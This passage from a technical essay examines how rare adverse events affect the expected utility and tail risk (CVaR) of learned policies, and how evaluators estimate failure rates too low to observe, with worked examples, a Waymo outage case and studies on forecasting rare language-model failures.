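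Retraining in calm conditions gives the same result. In the version of the example where the policy can choose its action at every step, the best policy at a 1% adverse-event rate is aggressive at all 20 steps.

A record can also contain few switches by chance. At a constant rate of 4%, a record of 100 steps that begin in normal conditions has an 8.7% chance of containing at most one switch. A developer who estimates the rate from such a record gets 1% or less and chooses A.

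When adverse events are rare, most evaluation periods have fewer of them than the long-run average. If an event occurs on average once in ten periods, independently of the past, about nine periods in ten contain none. In those periods, a policy that gave up protection to perform slightly better in ordinary conditions scores higher than one that kept it.

### How far a change in frequency can move a policy's value

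The simulation lemma limits how much a fixed policy's expected utility can change when its environment changes. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to measure the effect of errors in a learned model of the environment, but the mathematics is the same when the environment itself changes. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let δ be the largest change in expected reward in any state, and ρ the largest amount of probability that moves from some next states to others. The policy's values in the two environments, V and V̂, then satisfy:

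|V − V̂| ≤ δ / (1 − γ) + γρ / (1 − γ)²

The first term matches the earlier bound for changed rewards and grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the effective planning horizon. The second grows with the square of that horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that errors in a model's transition probabilities are therefore more serious than errors in its rewards.

The square is easier to explain for a run of H steps without discounting, where the bound becomes:

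|V − V̂| ≤ Hδ + ρH(H − 1) / 2

At each step, the extra probability that a run moves to a worse state is at most ρ. Such a move after the first step can lose 1 point on each of the remaining H − 1 steps, a move after the second can lose H − 2 points, and so on. These possible losses add up to H(H − 1)/2. A longer horizon gives a run more chances to move to a worse state and increases the possible loss from each early move.

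In the two-policy example, raising the switch rate from 2% to 4% gives ρ = 0.02. B's rewards range from −2 to 1, a spread of 3 points, and a switch can come before any of the 20 rewards. The bound is therefore 3 × 0.02 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 12.6 points, and B's actual loss is 8.7. For the same change in switch rate, doubling the horizon to 40 steps raises the bound to 49.2 points and the actual loss to 23.5, which is 2.7 times the loss over 20 steps.

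Over long horizons the lemma becomes too pessimistic, because it counts the same probability as diverging more than once. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.02, its bound on the change is 198 points, although no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the two environments still agree. At least 1 − ρ of this share remains after each step, which limits the change to 66 points in the same case.

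No smaller limit is possible, because a pair of environments reaches this one. In one, the policy stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has a probability ρ per step of falling permanently into a state that gives no reward. Policy B's environments have the same structure. When the switch rate rises from 0% to 2%, its expected utility falls from 20 to 8.86, the largest fall possible for rewards with that range over 20 steps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement must come from how developers train a model of the environment, since sharper analysis cannot help much.

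To use the bound, an evaluator needs the largest error in any state's transition probabilities, which is hardest to estimate where data are scarce. The bound also covers only the average, and tail measures can respond differently to the same change.

### Systems tuned to expected disturbances

In a theory from physics and engineering, this kind of fragility is a general result of optimisation. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, argue that systems designed for high output under a known hazard become robust to that hazard but very sensitive to design flaws and unexpected changes. They illustrate this with a forest on a square grid, where a spark burns every tree connected to the point where it lands. The designer knows how likely a spark is at each point and arranges trees and firebreaks to leave as many trees standing as possible on average.

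Firebreaks take space from trees, so the best design puts many of them where sparks are likely and leaves large unbroken tracts elsewhere. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the model. In two dimensions, the best size for a patch of trees is proportional to the local spark probability raised to the power −2/3. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best patch is 100 times larger, and any spark that lands there burns 100 times as much forest.

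Carlson and Doyle report that if sparks start to land evenly across a forest designed for a bell-shaped distribution of sparks, larger fires become more likely than smaller ones. A randomly planted forest isn't sensitive in this way to where sparks land, but it yields less. The learned policy A makes a trade similar to the designer's, giving up caution for 0.2 points a step as the designer gives up firebreaks for timber.

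The model assumes a designer who knows the spark distribution, for instance from past fires, and maximises the average yield after a single spark. Carlson and Doyle say that the model does not realistically represent any specific system. But in *Complexity and robustness* (2002), they also make the much broader claim that the combination of robustness and fragility is among the most important features of complex systems and is not an accident of evolution.

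Newman and colleagues object that the theory assumes the designer is indifferent to risk. When they made the designer averse to large losses, the resulting design eliminated total losses and made other very large fires much rarer, while the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900. They conjecture that this forest would also lose less if the spark distribution changed. So the fragility depends partly on the choice to maximise an average, although they acknowledge that protecting against large losses may reduce the average yield more in other models.

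Other criticism concerns the theory's prediction that fire sizes follow a power law, in which the number of fires above a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. Newman and colleagues calculate a power of −3/2, but records of real forest fires give about −1/2. *Re-inventing Willis* adds that Carlson and Doyle obtain their power law only by assuming other power laws. These objections weaken the theory as an account of real fires, but they do not affect the simpler point that maximising an average removes protection wherever the expected loss is small.

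### More frequent, more severe, simultaneous or new

A policy can be robust to one kind of change and fragile to another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes by the part of the interaction they affect: the starting state, the observations, the execution of actions, the transitions or the rewards. In its experiments with three learning algorithms in a simple grid world, the ranking of the algorithms depended on which part changed. For adverse events, it is useful to separate four kinds of change, because old data help more with some than with others.

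When a known event becomes more frequent, transition probabilities change, but the policy's response to each event stays the same. An evaluator can therefore still learn from old runs that contain the event by reweighting them. In the two-policy example, doubling the switch rate to 4% raises the share of runs with a switch from 33% to 56%.

A known event can also become more severe. If only the amount of harm it causes changes, the evaluator can treat this as a change in value weights. But the policy may also need to respond differently. For example, a car has to brake earlier when a road becomes more slippery, and old runs in which it braked late do not show how well the policy would brake earlier.

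Events that arrive together can overwhelm a shared resource even if the policy handles each one well. If 800 driverless cars each need remote help 1% of the time, independently of one another, about 8 will need it at once, and 20 operators are almost always enough. But if a common cause makes 10% of the cars need help at the same moment, 80 cars will need the same 20 operators, a problem that data on single cars would not reveal.

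Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar problem when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The procedure had worked in smaller outages, but this one produced a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed responses and added to congestion.

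Waymo (2026) reported to California's public utilities regulator that traffic signals began to fail around noon without notable trouble for its cars. By about 5 pm, the cars were sending many more requests than usual, and those waiting for an answer stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times and that at least three cars hindered emergency services, in one case delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes.

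The case provides good evidence about simultaneous events but little about scarce training data. Waymo had introduced the confirmation procedure as a precaution during early deployment. Stopping to ask is cautious, but its safety depended on someone being free to answer. Waymo has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests. It can also now tell its cars that an area has lost power, which reduces the number of requests.

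Old data help least with events that the policy has never encountered. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) trained a system on images of handwritten digits. For each image, it could name a digit, earning 1 point if correct and nothing if wrong, or choose an action equivalent to asking for help, which always earned 0.25 points. When shown pictures of clothing instead, a standard policy, which picks the action with the highest predicted reward, asked for help less than 2% of the time. Such a policy asks for help only when no digit has a predicted reward above 0.25, and nothing in training had taught the network to predict low rewards for pictures of clothing.

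## When tail risk rises faster than average loss

When an adverse event becomes more common, a policy's average score and its tail measures both get worse, but rarely by the same amount. Which one worsens more depends mainly on how rare the event was initially. A case with only two outcomes shows why.

### A gain of 1 or a loss of 100

Suppose a run gains 1 point, except that with probability q it loses 100. Its expected utility is:

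E[U] = (1 − q) − 100q = 1 − 101q

As long as q is no larger than α, the worst fraction α of runs contains every disaster, and ordinary runs fill the remaining α − q. Each ordinary run counts as a loss of −1, so:

CVaR = (100q − (α − q)) / α = 101q/α − 1

Both formulas are linear in q, but the line for CVaR is 1/α times as steep, or 20 times at α = 5%. Raising q from 0.1% to 0.2% lowers expected utility from 0.90 to 0.80 and raises CVaR from 1.02 to 3.04. Once q reaches α, disasters make up all of the worst 5% of outcomes, and CVaR stays at 100 however common they become.

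| Probability of disaster, q | Expected utility | CVaR, α = 5% | CVaR, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 1.02 | 9.1 |
| 0.2% | 0.80 | 3.04 | 19.2 |
| 1% | −0.01 | 19.2 | 100 |
| 5% | −4.05 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | −9.10 | 100 | 100 |

A smaller α makes CVaR more sensitive to very rare disasters, but it also makes CVaR saturate at a lower q. As q rises from 5% to 10%, expected utility falls by 5 points, but neither version of CVaR changes.

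If a change does not reduce the chance of exceeding any given loss, CVaR can rise by at most 20 times as much as the average loss. The average loss over all runs is 5% of CVaR plus 95% of the average loss in the best 95% of runs, and such a change cannot lower the average loss in those runs. The two-outcome case reaches this limit because the best 95% of runs gain 1 point both before and after the change.

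Expected utility falls by 11% while CVaR triples, but these percentages exaggerate the contrast because they depend on where the scale has its zero. The average shortfall from the ordinary gain of 1 doubles from 0.101 to 0.202, and the average shortfall in the worst 5% of outcomes doubles from 2.02 to 4.04. The violation probability also doubles. The absolute changes still matter because institutions set CVaR limits in points. The policy meets a limit of κ = 2 at q = 0.1% but exceeds it at 0.2%, when its expected utility is still 0.80.

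### CVaR as the average loss in a worse world

The factor 1/α and the saturation have a common explanation, which Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin, in *Generalized Deviations in Risk Analysis*, give in general form. CVaR equals the worst average loss that anyone could produce by changing how often outcomes occur, provided that no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as frequent:

CVaR = max E[Q · L], over all Q with 0 ≤ Q ≤ 1/α and E[Q] = 1

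Q multiplies each outcome's probability, and the condition E[Q] = 1 keeps the new probabilities adding up to 1. This is the dual form of CVaR. At α = 5%, the worst-case Q makes the worst 5% of outcomes 20 times as likely and removes the rest. A disaster's probability then rises from 0.1% to 2%, and the average loss is 0.02 × 100 − 0.98 = 1.02, the CVaR in the table. When the disaster's original probability q is 5%, its new probability is 100%, so a higher q cannot raise it.

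A limit on CVaR therefore also limits average loss when conditions change. If a policy's CVaR is at most κ, its average loss is also at most κ in any environment that makes no run more than 20 times as likely as under nominal conditions. This guarantee does not cover new kinds of event that had zero probability under nominal conditions.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves a version of this result for decisions made over many steps. At each step, an adversary can multiply the transition probabilities by factors that may vary, but the product of these factors along any run must not exceed 1/α. The highest average loss the adversary can cause is again the CVaR.

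In the two-policy example, the adversary's best choice is a 40% chance of a switch at step 1, a 65% chance at step 2 if none has happened yet, and a certain switch at step 3 if there has still been none. The chance at step 2 is about 33 times the nominal 2%, but it stays within the budget because a run gets through step 1 without a switch only 0.61 times as often as under nominal conditions, and 33 × 0.61 is about 20. B's average loss in this environment is 0.40 × 40 + 0.392 × 37 + 0.208 × 34 = 37.6, which equals its CVaR under nominal conditions.

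Every constant switch rate up to 40% also fits within the budget, so B's average loss cannot exceed 37.6 at any of them. This bound covers a wide range of conditions but is weak, because B can never lose more than 40.

### Disasters that need several events

In the two-outcome case, the probability of disaster is simply the frequency of the event. It can grow much faster than that frequency if a disaster takes several events. Suppose a system survives up to three faults a day and fails at the fourth. If faults occur independently, at an average of λ a day, their number N follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of failure is:

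P(N ≥ 4) = 1 − e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

Doubling λ from 1 to 2 raises this probability from 1.9% to 14.3%, a factor of 7.5, while the average repair cost only doubles. The factor is larger when faults are rarer. For small λ, the probability is close to λ⁴/24, so doubling λ multiplies it by nearly 2⁴, or 16.

Tail risk can jump even more steeply when a resource is shared. In the earlier example, 20 remote operators serve 800 driverless cars. If each car independently needs help 1% of the time, more than 20 cars need it at once less than 0.01% of the time. If that rate doubles to 2%, the average number of cars needing help at once rises from 8 to 16, which is still within the operators' capacity, but more than 20 cars need help at once about 13% of the time. Someone who tracked only the average workload would miss this increase in overloads.

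### A wider spread of losses

Conditions can also become more variable without becoming worse on average. Suppose losses follow a normal distribution and the limit lies four standard deviations above the average loss. The chance of exceeding it is 0.0032%. If the standard deviation grows by 25%, the same limit is 4/1.25 = 3.2 standard deviations away, and the chance rises to 0.069%, about 22 times as high. The relative increase is larger for more distant limits. The same change multiplies the chance by 2.4 for a limit at two standard deviations and by about 800 for one at six.

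CVaR reacts far less than the chance of crossing a distant limit. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) showed that, for normally distributed losses, CVaR equals the average loss plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. At α = 5% the multiple is 2.06, so a 25% wider spread raises the distance between CVaR and the average by 25%. An institution that relies on CVaR alone could therefore miss a 22-fold increase in the chance of crossing a distant limit. The earlier ceiling of 20 does not apply here because a wider spread makes good outcomes better as well as bad outcomes worse, so CVaR rises while the average loss stays the same.

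Lorig (2026), in *Optimal Control of the Ethena Yield-Bearing Stablecoin*, measured this effect on a fixed policy in simulation. Ethena issues a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. Ethena holds the cryptocurrency Ether in a form that earns regular rewards, and bets against an equal amount of Ether in the futures market, so that gains and losses from changes in Ether's price cancel out. While the futures trade above the current price, traders on the other side of the bet also pay Ethena a fee. The policy sets how fast Ethena enlarges or reduces this position as the gap between the two prices fluctuates.

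Lorig calculated the best policy for a calm market, kept it fixed, and ran 10,000 simulated paths at each of three levels of volatility in the price gap:

| Volatility of the price gap | Mean final wealth | Median final wealth | Paths that lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.05% |
| Doubled | 0.181 | 0.165 | 4.7% |
| Tripled | 0.212 | 0.176 | 11.0% |

The mean even rose, probably because the policy builds its position faster when the gap is wide and so gains from larger swings on average. Someone comparing only the means would conclude that volatility helps the policy.

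The shape of the normal distribution explains most of the growth in losing paths. A 0.05% chance of loss puts the break-even point about 3.3 standard deviations below the mean. Doubling the spread cuts that distance to 1.65 standard deviations, which would give losses on 5.0% of paths, and tripling the spread cuts it to 1.1, which would give losses on 13.6%.

The 0.05% figure for the calm case is only 5 paths out of 10,000, so the increase is clear but its exact ratio is uncertain. Lorig also reports how many paths lost money but not their CVaR, and varied only the volatility. The model leaves out events such as the collapse of an exchange, which could cause much larger losses.

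Lorig derived the policy from equations instead of training it, so the study doesn't show whether learning tends to produce such policies. But the simulation uses the policy only as a fixed rule, so a learned policy that chose the same trades would lose money on the same paths.

### Heavy-tailed losses

Under a normal distribution, the chance of a loss falls more and more steeply as the loss gets larger. Under a heavy-tailed distribution it falls slowly, so extreme losses are much less unusual. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use a standard heavy-tailed form, the generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that a loss exceeds y is:

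P(L > y) = (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

The number s sets the scale of the losses, and a larger ξ makes the tail heavier. With ξ = 0.4, the value in one of their test problems, the comparison with normal losses is as follows:

| | Normal losses | Heavy-tailed losses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss four standard deviations above the average | 0.0032% | 0.62% |
| The same limit after the spread grows by 25% | 0.069% | 0.95% |
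| Ratio | 22 | 1.5 |

The wider spread has the same effect as moving the limit in from 4 to 3.2 of the old standard deviations. Under the normal distribution, this makes exceeding the limit far more likely. Under the heavy-tailed one, the chance rises by a factor of less than 1.25^2.5, or about 1.75, however distant the limit.

Despite this small ratio, heavy-tailed losses start with about 200 times the risk of normal losses, and the wider spread adds five times as many percentage points to that risk. For estimating the risk of exceeding a distant limit, wrongly assuming normal losses is a far bigger mistake than getting the spread wrong by 25%.

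The difference shows up in CVaR only if α is small. At α = 5%, CVaR is 2.1 standard deviations above the average for the normal losses and 2.6 for the heavy-tailed ones. At α = 0.1%, it is 3.4 standard deviations above the average for the normal losses and 16.6 for the heavy-tailed ones.

In another example, Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained two neural network policies to protect the seller of a stock option, who owes money if the stock's price ends far above its starting point. Each day for 63 days, the policy decides how much of the stock to hold. Both were trained to reduce CVaR at α = 0.1%, and they differed only in how training estimated CVaR from the simulated losses.

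In 100,000 simulated markets, the two policies performed almost identically. Both had an average loss of −1.31, which is a small gain, and in 5% of markets the first lost more than 6.23 and the second more than 6.11. The researchers then simulated 3,000 markets from the 0.1% in which the seller owes the most, where the first policy lost an average of 17.49 and the second 10.03.

If extreme markets became ten times as common, the overall averages would rise by only about 0.17 and 0.10. The averages, and even a tenfold change in them, would be easy to overlook, although one policy loses 7 points more than the other whenever an extreme market occurs.

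### Duffey's claim in his own example

Duffey states that modest increases in the frequency or severity of adverse conditions can affect tail risk disproportionately while leaving expected utility largely unchanged. He gives no figures for this. His two-policy example makes it possible to check, and for frequency the result is the opposite. Doubling the switch rate from 2% to 4% per step has these effects:

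| | A at 2% | A at 4% | B at 2% | B at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 8.8 | −2.7 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| CVaR | 47.4 | 49.4 | 37.6 | 39.4 |
| Violation probability | 7.8% | 15.1% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

B's expected utility falls by 8.7 points, almost to zero, while its CVaR rises by only 1.8. At the higher rate, 4% of runs switch at step 1 and lose 40. The rest of the worst 5% are runs that switch at step 2 and lose 37, so CVaR is (4 × 40 + 1 × 37) / 5 = 39.4.

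B's CVaR has little room to rise because a third of all runs already contain a switch at the nominal rate, many more than it takes to fill the worst 5%. More frequent switches can only replace the losses of 34 and 37 in that 5% with losses of 40, so B's CVaR reaches 40 at a switch rate of 5% and stops rising. About 99% of the fall in expected utility comes from the other 95% of runs, which CVaR does not include.

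This can distort an acceptance decision. Under limits of ε = 5% and κ = 40, B still passes at a 4% switch rate, even though it has almost no expected utility left. Its CVaR cannot exceed 40 at any switch rate, so raising the rate can only make B fail the violation limit, which happens above 5%.

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, prefer a measure that does not saturate in this way. They add up the losses beyond a limit, each weighted by its probability, without dividing by the probability of the tail. For B and a limit of −40, this gives 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 at the nominal rate and 1.6 at the doubled rate. They define fragility as the sensitivity of this measure to the spread of outcomes. CVaR responds sharply to rare disasters in the two-outcome case, so their description of it as "totally ineffective" is too strong, but it does not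 reflect further increases in the probability of events that are already common.

### When the claim holds

Duffey's claim about frequency becomes correct if switches are rare enough. Each row below doubles the switch rate for policy B:

| Switch rate per step | Share of runs with a switch | Fall in expected utility | Rise in CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 2% to 4% | 0.6 | 12.4 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 10% to 18% | 2.9 | 7.6 |
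| 1% to 2% | 18% to 33% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 2% to 4% | 33% to 56% | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| 4% to 8% | 56% to 81% | 12.2 | 0.6 |

Fewer than 5% of runs contain a switch even after the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. CVaR therefore rises by exactly 20 times the fall in expected utility, as in the two-outcome case, while expected utility falls by only 3%. Each further doubling of the rate lowers expected utility more and raises CVaR less.

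Severity differs in that its effect on tail risk does not saturate, because a more costly event makes the worst runs worse even when they all contain it. In the earlier table of costs, raising the cost per adverse step from 2 to 2.2 lowered B's expected utility by 0.7 and raised its CVaR by 3.8. An average run has 3.7 adverse steps and a run in the worst 5% has about 19, so the increase applies about five times as often in the worst runs. The effect does stop growing when losses are capped. Taleb and Douady give the example of an insured house, whose owner loses no more than the deductible however bad the damage.

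Even for severity, "largely unchanged" understates the change in this example. The 10% increase in cost lowers B's expected utility by 8% and raises its CVaR by 10%.

The claim about frequency holds only if the share of runs that contain the event stays below α and the event's probability multiplied by its loss is small compared with what an ordinary run earns. The share must be counted per run, so it depends on run length as well as the switch rate per step. It passes 5% at a switch rate of 0.26% per step in 20-step runs and 0.026% in 200-step runs.

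## Estimating failure rates too low to appear in ordinary tests

Tail risk rises fastest when an adverse event is still too rare to fill the worst 5% of runs. Such events are also the hardest to observe. A policy that fails once in a million runs has a 90% chance of completing 100,000 test runs without a failure.

### What a clean record proves

If a policy fails in a fraction p of independent runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, an evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the upper bound:

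p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At 95% confidence, 1,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same conclusion then requires about 4.7 million runs in total, with no further failures.

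Measuring a rate takes more samples than bounding it. To reduce the standard error to 10% of the rate, an evaluator has to observe about 100 failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this takes about 100 billion samples for an event with a probability of 1 in a billion.

Suppose the chance of a switch in the two-policy example is 0.01% per step instead of 2%. Policy A then violates the limit in 0.04% of runs and policy B in 0.01%. In a test of 1,000 runs, A has a 67% chance of no violations and B has a 90% chance. If neither policy violates the limit in its test, both get the same upper bound of 0.3%, although A is four times as likely to violate the limit.

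The 3/n rule also requires independent runs. Suppose a fleet completes 3 million trips in 30 days without a failure, but the main hazard is a storm that affects every vehicle at once. The record then contains 30 independent runs, one per day, so the upper bound on the share of days with such a storm is about 10%.

### Why old records cannot fill the gap

Developers often have many records from an earlier policy or from human operators, and they can reweight these to estimate how a new policy would score. If the new policy would choose an action twice as often as the old one did in the same situation, each record of that action counts double. This method cannot evaluate actions that the old policy never chose, because there are no records of them to reweight.

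*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls these gaps blind spots and shows that more data of the same kind does not remove the error. The standard estimator in effect gives every untried action a reward of zero. In one of the paper's examples, rewards range from −1 to 0, so zero is the best possible reward. A bad policy with a true value of −0.7 can appear to have a value of −0.1, equal to that of the best policy in the example, if it takes untried actions 60% of the time.

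In the two-policy example, a log of B's runs shows how often switches occur and how much loss adverse steps cause. It doesn't show A's switch damage, which never occurs under B. A log without any switches doesn't even show the loss from adverse steps.

*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) offers an estimator for some incomplete records. It uses similar situations in which the old policy chose different actions. If an event is missing from the whole log, there are no similar cases to use, so evaluators have to stage it, simulate it or make an assumption about it.

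### Separating the event from the failure

Staging becomes practical once the evaluator splits the failure rate into two factors:

P(failure) = P(event) × P(failure | event)

The second factor is the conditional failure rate, the chance that the policy fails given that the event has occurred. Suppose an evaluator stages an event 1,000 times and the policy fails 20 times, a conditional rate of 2%. If the event occurs once in 10,000 uses, the policy fails because of it about 2 times per million uses. At that rate, observing 20 such failures in ordinary use would take about 10 million uses. If the event becomes five times as frequent, the evaluator can calculate without new tests that the failure rate rises to 10 per million.

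Each factor has its own uncertainty. With 20 failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% interval for the conditional rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The event's frequency is estimated from other data, such as weather records or equipment logs, which may be much more plentiful than records of the policy. But if those data contain only ten events, the true frequency could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the estimate.

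The calculation also assumes that the staged events resemble real ones. If the evaluator stages mild sensor faults and the real faults are severe, the 2% is too low. It further assumes that the policy doesn't affect how often the event occurs. A car that follows others closely meets more emergencies, so a frequency measured with cautious drivers would be too low for it. Failures from other causes must be added to the result. A policy that also fails once per million uses without the event has a total rate of 3 per million.

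Multiplying the old failure rate per event by a higher event frequency gives the wrong result when events interact. Suppose the policy fails in 2% of events when a human helper is free and in 50% when it has to wait for one. While events are rare, a helper is always free. If events become five times as frequent, reaching 500 per million uses, and a fifth of them now involve a wait, the failure rate per event rises to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%. The policy then fails 58 times per million uses instead of the predicted 10.

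The San Francisco power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote workers with a surge of requests. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at a later hearing that the surge had also delayed a second safeguard, its hotline for first responders.

Clustering matters even without a shared resource. If the conditional rate stays at 2%, the average number of failures is the same whether events arrive evenly or all on one day, but many failures on the same day are much more likely when the events arrive together. An institution that can cope with only one failure at a time needs to know the probability of many same-day failures as well as the average.

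### How importance sampling works

Staging every event by hand is slow, and many failures depend on when an event occurs or on what else happens in the run. Importance sampling automates the same idea. The evaluator draws runs from a proposal distribution, which makes failures more common, and then corrects for the change. A run that the proposal makes 1,000 times as likely counts for a thousandth of a run:

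estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the run's probability under nominal conditions, and q(xᵢ) is its probability under the proposal. The estimate equals the true rate on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that nominal conditions can.

Take policy A with a switch chance of 0.01% per step, and let the proposal raise that chance to 20%. As before, A violates the limit only if the switch comes within the first four steps:

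| First adverse step | Nominal probability | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 20.0% | 0.00050 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 16.0% | 0.00062 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 12.8% | 0.00078 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 10.2% | 0.00098 |

About 59% of the simulated runs now violate the limit. In 1,000 runs, the evaluator can expect 200 violations from a switch at step 1, 160 from step 2, 128 from step 3 and 102 from step 4. Each group's weights add up to about 0.1, for a total of 0.4. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.04%. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the rate takes about 80 runs, compared with 250,000 for plain sampling.

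The evaluator can reuse these runs if the event becomes more frequent. At a switch chance of 0.02% per step, the weights of the violating runs roughly double and the estimate becomes 0.08%.

A poor proposal can be worse than plain sampling. Suppose a proposal puts half its runs on a switch at step 1 but gives a first switch at each of steps 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 1 in a million. In 99.7% of tests with 1,000 runs, none of these later switches appears, and the estimate is about 0.01%, a quarter of the true rate. In the other 0.3% of tests, a single run with a weight of about 100 raises the estimate to about 10%, 250 times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every test makes failures look rarer than they are.

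Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage and point out that the usual diagnostic, the spread of the observed weights, can miss it. In the example, the violating runs in nearly every test have identical weights, so the estimate looks stable.

### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

The dangerous runs are obvious in the two-policy example, but for a neural network that controls a robot, the evaluator has to identify them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) does this with a failure predictor, a second network that uses the starting conditions to estimate how likely the agent is to fail.

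Uesato and colleagues needed examples of failure to train their predictor, but a good agent fails too rarely to supply them. They tested simulated humanoid robots that had to stand without falling. After about 300,000 episodes of training, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. But the same agents had fallen often early in training. Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on those early failures and also gave it the stage of training, so that it could learn which starting positions were difficult and how the risk changed as the agent improved.

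One way to find a failure is to draw many starting positions, use a predictor to estimate the risk of failure from each, run the agent from the riskiest one, and repeat. Running the predictor takes almost no computation compared with running the agent. To estimate the failure rate, an evaluator can accept each randomly drawn starting position with a probability that rises with its predicted risk, run the agent only from accepted positions, and apply importance weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

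They did the same for agents that drove a simulated car and had to avoid hitting walls. For the estimates, the target was to be within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts:

| Task | Episodes, plain sampling | Episodes, with predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid: find one failure (median) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Driving: find one failure (median) | 1,000 | 5 |
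| Driving: estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |

The saving in testing is far larger for finding a failure than for estimating a failure rate. A tester can produce a failure by exploiting one known weakness, but to estimate the rate, they must account for every kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs. A search for the smallest or most likely change that breaks a policy therefore does not give a failure rate by itself.

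The predictor also helped Uesato and colleagues choose between agents. They compared 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training. Under plain sampling, 36 of them never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. With the predictor, they selected an agent more than three times as reliable as the one they would have selected, on average, with plain sampling.

The method assumes that earlier agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient when they don't. The predictor could then rate a dangerous starting position as safe, causing the under-coverage described above. They found no sign of this in their two tasks, where they could check the estimates against up to 20 million episodes of plain sampling. That check isn't possible for a system whose failures are impractical to sample. As a partial safeguard, they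 suggest running plain sampling alongside the predictor and using the plain-sampling estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes.

### Forecasting from a small set of queries

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has its own failure probability. A standard evaluation uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while a widely used model receives billions a day. Even if each query had a 1 in a million chance of a harmful answer, a million queries would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

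In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the risk of a large deployment from a small evaluation. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Let pₙ be the failure probability that only 1 query in n exceeds. They assume that the score −ln(−ln pₙ) rises linearly with ln n. They fit this line to the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation and extend it to larger n.

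Suppose p₁₀₀ is 10⁻⁶ and p₁₀₀₀ is 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. If the score follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries. It falls to 2.67 for 1 query in 10,000, a failure probability of 0.2%, and to 1.78 for 1 query in 100,000, a failure probability of 1.7%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the measured value. The share was 72% across all their settings for this task, including evaluations with only 100 queries. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest. Their method's average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of its errors were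 very large.

These tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, but real deployments can be millions of times larger. The line is fitted to only ten points, so it depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the evaluation. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed answer, which takes little compute but omits other answers with the same content.

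### Estimating the failure rate of a single query

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a language model will give a harmful answer to a given query. They sample answers from a proposal distribution, which is an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. A language model classifies each answer as harmful or not, and importance weights convert the results into a rate for the original model.

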